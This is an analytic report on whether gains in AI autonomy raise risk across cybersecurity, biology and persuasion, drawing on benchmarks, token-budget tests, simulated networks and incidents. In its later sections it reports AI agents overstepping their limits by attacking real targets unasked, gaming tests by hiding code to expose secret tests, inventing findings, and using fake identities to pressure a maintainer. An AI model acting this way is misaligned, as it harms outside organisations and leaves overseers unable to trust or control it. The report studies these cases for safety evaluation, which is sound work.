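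AISI's figures are closer to what the frameworks cover. After its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than a 4.7-month doubling time would predict, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had become too easy to measure the two models. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task to keep results comparable. It says this understates what the models can do, especially the recent ones, which gain most from a higher limit.

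AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate for cyber tasks. This supports the idea of a shared gain, but the two measures are not independent, because finding a flaw in a program is a software skill and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. A similar doubling time in biology would be much stronger evidence.

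AISI has also tested some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, at least a 28-fold rise in the odds of success. On METR's tasks, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length. If the same relationship held for the replication tests, the rise would correspond to at least five and a half doublings of the time horizon, or one every 4.3 months or less. This rough conversion suggests that replication skills improved about as fast as software and cyber skills did. We would expect that if a common factor drove the gains, and the tests include skills that few developers have an obvious commercial reason to train. Still, passing tests of component skills is much easier than surviving on real servers whose owners are trying to remove the model.

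METR's latest time-horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether software is speeding up relative to other domains. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was then using. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had, for example, hidden code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

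Comparing rates of progress between domains is difficult even with good tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show a sudden jump in one domain, but not whether cybersecurity has improved faster than mathematics over several years. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals, so a rise from 40% to 60% on one test may be a larger or smaller gain than the same rise on another. Time horizons avoid some of this problem because an hour of human work is the same unit in every domain, although each extra hour may not add the same amount of difficulty.

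Gains might also arrive together because the common factor is partly an ability to do work that a computer can mark. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon for real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

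If this explanation is right, general gains should appear first in harmful tasks with clear feedback. A model can practise writing exploits millions of times because each one either works or doesn't. It can't practise growing a pathogen that way, and it gets much slower feedback on whether a long fraud is succeeding.

The newest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved at several kinds of office work at once. OpenAI launched it on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's own results. The model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on projects in consulting, finance and design. The ECI does not measure cost, but the lower cost may matter as much for misuse as the higher scores, because people can make more attempts for the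 same money.

### Which thresholds models have reached

Developers' findings provide a different kind of trend data. The table dates each finding by when the developer reported it, or an outside evaluator in the last row, so an earlier model may have already reached the same threshold.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | Treated as reached |
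| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as reached because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4, automating entry-level research | Not reached, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, help with known chemical or biological weapons | Reached |
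| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2, help with novel ones | Not reached |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Not reached: no sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's models, assessed by METR | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Disputed |

The dispute in the last row arose from METR's study inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

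Those figures don't establish Cotra's claim, though it may be right. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without significant AI contributions. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the central estimate would be just short of doubling. If AI caused 60% of it, for example, progress without AI would have been 1.36 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by only 1.4. The redacted evidence may make METR's case stronger than the public numbers do, but outsiders can't judge that.

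A threshold for acceleration can also miss general gains. If the best model improves by 14 points every year, progress never accelerates, so no model reaches the threshold. Yet on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, each 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 19. Steady general gains could make models far more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity without changing the rate of progress that Anthropic monitors.

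A general gain in ability could produce staggered crossings if the thresholds are at different heights. This is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI reached High in biology seven months before it reached High in cybersecurity. The best model on Epoch's index in July 2025 scored 147.5, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 156.2 the following February. If High in cybersecurity requires about nine more points of general ability than High in biology, a single steady trend would have produced both dates.

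That explanation is consistent, but the dates are a weak test of it, because one can place thresholds on a rising line to match any set of dates. A stronger test would need several developers to use the same thresholds. If a common factor dominated, their models would cross those thresholds in the same order and at about the same general score. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy, so even the two leading developers cannot be compared this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does show that the company treats a single model as risky in both biology and cybersecurity. It released the model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra safeguards in both fields.

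A large jump in one domain would be better evidence against a common factor than the order in which models crossed the thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. Seven months is about eight points at the index's usual pace, nearly as much as the gap between OpenAI's biology and cyber crossings. A developer that made a similar jump in cybersecurity alone could have reached the two thresholds at almost the same time.

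However, an early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump was specific to cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, a later model, was close to the usual trend on the general index, which suggests at least some of the jump was.

OpenAI's thresholds demand different amounts of ability and autonomy, which probably explains the order of the crossings better than any difference in rates of progress. Good advice to a novice may be enough for High in biology, while a model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating a whole attack, and Astra reached Critical through unguided exploit work. Each step required more autonomy than the one before. Rising autonomy would produce that order, but so would rising cyber skill, and three crossings by one company are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. The staggered dates are therefore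 only very weak evidence against a common multiplier.

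## Controlled tests of autonomy within single domains

An experimenter can measure what autonomy adds in one domain by taking a single model and changing only how independently it works, for example by giving it more time, better tools or less human help. The model's knowledge stays the same, so any difference in results comes from the change. AISI has run tests close to this in cybersecurity, mathematics, software and medicine by changing how long a model may keep working. In biology, the largest laboratory trial measured how much a chatbot helps a novice, and a large study of persuasion tested whether a chatbot out-argues skilled people, but neither varied autonomy.

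### Larger budgets for the same model

A token budget caps how much text a model can process in one attempt. Testers set the cap, but the benefit of raising it depends on the model's ability. Another ten million tokens can help a model that notices its mistakes and tries something else, but not one that keeps repeating a failed step. The gain from a larger budget is therefore a reasonable measure of persistence and error recovery, though some of the gain comes from luck on the extra tries.

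AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a criminal could easily afford a larger budget than many evaluators allow.

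AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon. One recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. That sixfold gain equals roughly a year of progress between models, at the doubling time AISI estimated in February. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14 hours, although the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the longest ones first.

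For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with a larger token budget. A cyber test with a small budget measures only part of autonomy's contribution, and the missing part grows as models get better at using extra tokens. This weakens the objection that good domain tests already include autonomy.

The effect is much less consistent outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold for all of them. Each model made ten attempts at every task. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published evaluations.

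| Benchmark | Kind of work | Change in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
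| HealthBench (hard version) | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

Persistence still helps in software, where the gains were small because the typical budgets were already large. AISI found that scores on the two software benchmarks were about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model giving medical advice in a conversation can't test its answers that way. The mathematics result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

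McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of minimal outside help by telling the model, in half of the attempts, whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded. A model that can test its own answers seems to need less help from a person, although SWE-Bench Pro only partly fits this pattern.

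Another test compared one long attempt with several shorter ones for the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks in which the model changes a computer system as it works. A network intrusion is much more like the second kind of task, so an attacker probably can't replace a persistent model with many tries by a less persistent one.

### From chatbot to agent

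Budget tests start with a model that is already working as an agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people using chatbots. In an earlier RAND study, participants had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 to attempt a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even if they had some cybersecurity background.

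RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stalled.

This is a very large change, but RAND altered several things at once. The models were newer, they had tools, and no human was deciding what to try next. To isolate autonomy, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents or give people the 2026 models as chatbots. AISI's finding that older models made less use of large budgets suggests that the newer models explain at least part of the change.

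Irregular separates cyber skill from autonomy differently, by giving a model both short tasks and whole attack scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence tasks or recover from their own errors. GPT-5.3-Codex's results fitted this pattern. Since both kinds of test draw on much the same knowledge, the gap between the scores is probably a better measure of autonomy than either score alone.

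If a new model improved on the scenarios but not on the short tasks, that would be good evidence for a general agentic gain. The latest results are less clear, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test. Astra also did better on attacks against current commercial products, where the success rate on the easiest group rose from 14% to 63%. Skill and autonomy seem to have improved together, so a cyber threshold would have registered the change.

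### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, test whether a model can sustain a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 runs. No model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

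A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 runs, and AISI found that it also completed a second range in 3 of 10. Ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. Completing the second range is better evidence that the later version had improved, because no model had done so before.

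The average number of steps gives a rough idea of how reliable each model was. Suppose that every step has the same chance $q$ of success and that the first failure ends the run. The average number of steps completed is then

$$\frac{q(1-q^{32})}{1-q}$$

An average of 16 steps implies a failure rate of 4.7% per step, and an average of 22 implies 2.4%. Halving the failure rate would raise the chance of finishing from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than these rates predict, perhaps because the later steps were harder, but with ten runs each the shortfall could also be chance. The calculation can't show whether the improvement came from autonomy, because Mythos Preview was also very good at isolated hacking tasks, solving 73% of the expert-level ones.

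AISI said The Last Ones was easier than a real target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools. On 1 December 2026 it published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI gave the models an objective and no further guidance. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

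The two Astra models had the same success rate, but the newer one was faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. A threshold based on whether a model can complete the attack would not distinguish between them.

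These results are not evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not show AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

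AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It thinks human guidance could improve the results, so the unaided success rate may understate what a skilled criminal could do with the same model. A test of autonomy as a multiplier would also compare how much human labour each successful attack needed with different models.

### Acting outside the assigned scope

AISI told the models to attack in the range tests, but in September 2026 it reported on simulations that tested whether a model would attack targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

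The rate of completed attacks depends on ability as well as propensity, so these figures don't establish that propensity rose. A model that tried such an attack in 30% of runs would complete it in about 6% of runs if a fifth of its attempts worked, and in about 29% if nearly all of them did. A difference in ability could therefore explain the whole gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, even if both tried equally often. OpenAI reports from its own evaluations that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That could be true even though Astra does more damage when it goes outside that scope.

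Astra's behaviour makes the results harder to interpret. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. The other two models never asked for permission. AISI then tightened the instructions, restricting the models to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

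AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. It concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt similar attacks outside one, and its July runs on the live internet are more direct evidence on that question. The simulation supports treating autonomy as partly a separate risk, because no criminal directed the attacks. But the attacks required strong cyber skills, so they don't show a model causing severe harm without a dangerous ability in any listed domain.

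### A laboratory trial of assistance

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

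Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, it had only roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with no benefit or even slight harm, but probably rule out a very large benefit.

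Some results suggested a real effect. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models often made mistakes in the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

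The trial measured assistance, because the model only answered questions while participants decided what to ask, judged the replies and did all the bench work by hand. The model received results only if someone described them or uploaded a picture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI's smaller budget for one cyber task, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the effect of adding tools, such as software that automates laboratory work.

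The trial also used old models. It began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks or so. Such results can quickly become outdated. RAND's cyber study also found no significant uplift from the chatbots of mid-2025, but agents running newer models solved the same challenges less than a year later.

Biology may not follow the same pattern, because an agent can complete a hacking challenge alone, but a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. The disagreement is about what held the novices back. A more autonomous model would help little until it could control the equipment if they mainly lacked manual skill, but it could help a lot if they mainly struggled with planning, choosing materials and spotting errors, because it could take over those jobs. Hong and colleagues found evidence of both problems.

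Developers' threshold findings also don't separate the effect of autonomy from that of other capabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 could have reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, through more knowledge, better explanations or a greater ability to work through a problem alone.

### Persuasion without a long task

Harmful manipulation is a risk domain in the EU's code, and persuasion was one in OpenAI's 2023 framework. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that a model's ability in this domain can rise without any long-range autonomy. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with someone trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

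The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, when both were measured against a neutral conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human speeds and message lengths. Under these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could deliver and how quickly. A time horizon measures neither, so a model with a 15-minute horizon might be as persuasive in this setting as one with a 15-hour horizon.

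Autonomy may matter more for a long campaign. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lasting change of opinion might therefore need repeated conversations. The researchers also supplied paid participants who were willing to talk, whereas a real campaign would have to find people, keep its accounts open and follow up over months. A more autonomous model could do more of this work, although ordinary software can already send messages in bulk. The gain would probably come from more conversations, which a test of how persuasive each conversation is would not measure.

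### Comparing the effects

These experiments changed different things and used different units, so it would be misleading to rank the domains by effect size.

| Domain | What changed | Effect | What the effect reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours | Persistence on tasks a model can check |
| Cybersecurity | People with 2025 chatbots, then 2026 agents | Harder challenges went from almost never solved to all solved | Autonomy and newer models together |
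| Medicine | Token budget, from 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | Persistence on advice a model cannot easily check |
| Biology | Chatbots added to internet access | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) | Assistance to novices |
| Persuasion | Human limits on speed and length removed | 4.2 points | Speed and volume of information |

The budget tests are the fairest comparison because they keep the model the same. They suggest that autonomy's multiplying effect varies widely by domain, from large in hacking to almost none in medical conversations. If so, a rule that assumed the same increase in risk in every domain after a general gain in agentic ability would overstate some risks and understate others. Dangerous biology could be at either end of this range, since a model can check some computer-based design work but has to wait for someone to grow the cells.

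Even the budget tests don't completely separate autonomy from domain knowledge. A model with more knowledge of servers will detect a failed attack sooner, and so will use its extra tokens better. A developer could separate the two more fully by comparing one model before and after its agentic training, testing both versions on factual knowledge, short tasks and long tasks in each domain. If only the long-task scores rose, autonomy would be the likely cause.

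Biology still lacks a trial in which one group uses a model as a chatbot and another uses the same model as an agent. Such a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%, while Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. Measuring how far participants got, as that study also did, would require fewer people but give weaker evidence about whether a novice could finish.

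## Incidents and real misuse

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, AI agents carried out familiar kinds of cyberattack, such as stealing data and taking over servers. In one case, spies used agents to do most of the work of breaking into organisations' networks. In the others, agents attacked real people and organisations during tests without being told to. The known damage was far below what the frameworks call severe, but these cases provide direct evidence about what autonomy adds to a real attack and whether a model's assigned risk level gives any warning.

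### An espionage campaign with little human labour

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had lasted or how many agents took part, but groups of agents worked on several targets at once and kept track of their work over several days.

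People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours on an intrusion while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Assuming the shorter human times match the shorter Claude times, and the longer match the longer, Claude worked 18 to 30 hours for each hour a person spent. A test of whether a model can complete an attack would not measure this saving in labour.

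The 80–90% figure is doubtful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism from security specialists. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests but did not explain the calculation, and the figure measures Claude's share of the activity rather than of the skill involved. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical data that outsiders could use to test its account. Claude plausibly did most of the routine work, but the percentage is at best a rough estimate.

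The campaign is fairly good evidence for treating autonomy as a multiplier. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and Anthropic concluded that the group's capability came more from coordinating these tools than from technical innovation. In a campaign Anthropic had described a few months earlier, people still directed the operation throughout. However, nobody knows how many organisations the same spies would have breached without Claude.

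GTG-1002 is one of many groups. A public malware catalogue links another Anthropic misuse report, published in September 2026, to more than 30 tracked groups.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had instructions to solve its task in one specified way. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on the two models instead broke into Hugging Face's production systems without any person directing the attack.

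*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board that one agent had started on 8 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack.

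Other agents directed the attack. While one coordinating agent was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that coordinator.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data, along with passwords and keys to other internal systems. They went from one compromised process to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI said its own customers were unaffected, although agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

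Much of the agents' power came from sharing their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack needs three discoveries in a row, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. A lone agent would complete all three one time in a billion, and the chance that at least one of 700 agents working separately would do so is less than one in a million. If the 700 agents shared every discovery, the group would have about a 50% chance at each stage and a 13% chance of completing all three. An evaluation that scores each agent separately would not measure the gain from sharing.

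Persistence also played a part in agents' use of the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer.

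The research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. This could be an example of improved general agentic abilities raising risk, but Wijk and colleagues do not say how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents launched ran on the research model, they were no more likely to join the attack than the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

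The investigators disagree about the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the right answers but believed a grader would reject them for having cheated. OpenAI's grader did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

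Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be right about the goal, but some agents' reasoning acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and worth the risk to get a solution.

OpenAI also missed or failed to act on signs of the activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of behaviour, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible,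 and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July.

The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

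### Real targets in Anthropic's and AISI's tests

Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. It found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic had asked its models to attack test systems, but in each incident a model broke into a real organisation.

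The three models behaved differently once they reached real systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A test of hacking ability would not reveal this difference in propensity, although one run of each model is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

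The earliest cases dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find them. Anthropic said the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything themselves.

AISI's tests give a better idea of how often agents do this. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

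| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The true uncertainty is greater than the table shows, because the intervals treat the runs as independent and they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also accounted for most of the 19 actions.

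AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape from anything. It had not told them not to deceive people or attack outside targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

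### Self-reporting and missing runs

Developers investigated their own models in most of these cases, and they have reasons to present themselves as open, careful or technically advanced. They also have information nobody else has. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude but not how they misuse other models, so its reports cannot show how common such campaigns are overall.

The number of runs without an incident is rarely public. Anthropic's count works out to about one incident per 47,000 evaluation runs, compared with one affected run in 12 at AISI. But most of Anthropic's runs may have had no internet access, while AISI deliberately allowed it. Comparing agents' propensity to attack outsiders would require counting only the runs in which they had a real opportunity to do so.

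Many of the tests also ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that its production instructions and agent software could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. This suggests ordinary use is much safer, but OpenAI produced the estimate itself, using a test it designed after the incident. The estimate also offers little reassurance about internal research, where developers run new models with weaker restrictions.

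Nearly all the evidence comes from cybersecurity, partly because that is where people looked. Cyber evaluations give agents hacking tools and hard targets, and security systems record what the agents do. An agent that helped someone plan a fraud or a biological experiment would leave fewer obvious traces. These cases therefore can't show whether autonomy increases biological or manipulation risks as much as cyber risks.

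### Did the assigned levels give any warning?

| Case | Cyber level at the time | Warning from the level |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | None; Anthropic had no cyber threshold and did not give the model's overall safety level | None |
| Hugging Face | High for GPT-5.6 Sol; none published with the incident for the research model | Of the ability to attack, but not of agents attacking unasked |
| Anthropic's three breaches | None; Anthropic had no cyber threshold | None |
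| AISI's tests | High for GPT-5.6 Sol; none for Mythos 5 | Little: Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions |

The attack was close to what OpenAI's High level describes, though the table may suggest otherwise. OpenAI had also warned about models getting past their sandboxes more than a year before the incident, but it had set a threshold only for the cyber part of that warning, not for long-range autonomy.

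The founder of the Midas Project argues in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. That seems right, at least for the agents as a group, because they sustained an attack for days without human direction against targets that OpenAI itself described as hardened. Some experts also argued that the models had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not address this claim when Nolan asked.

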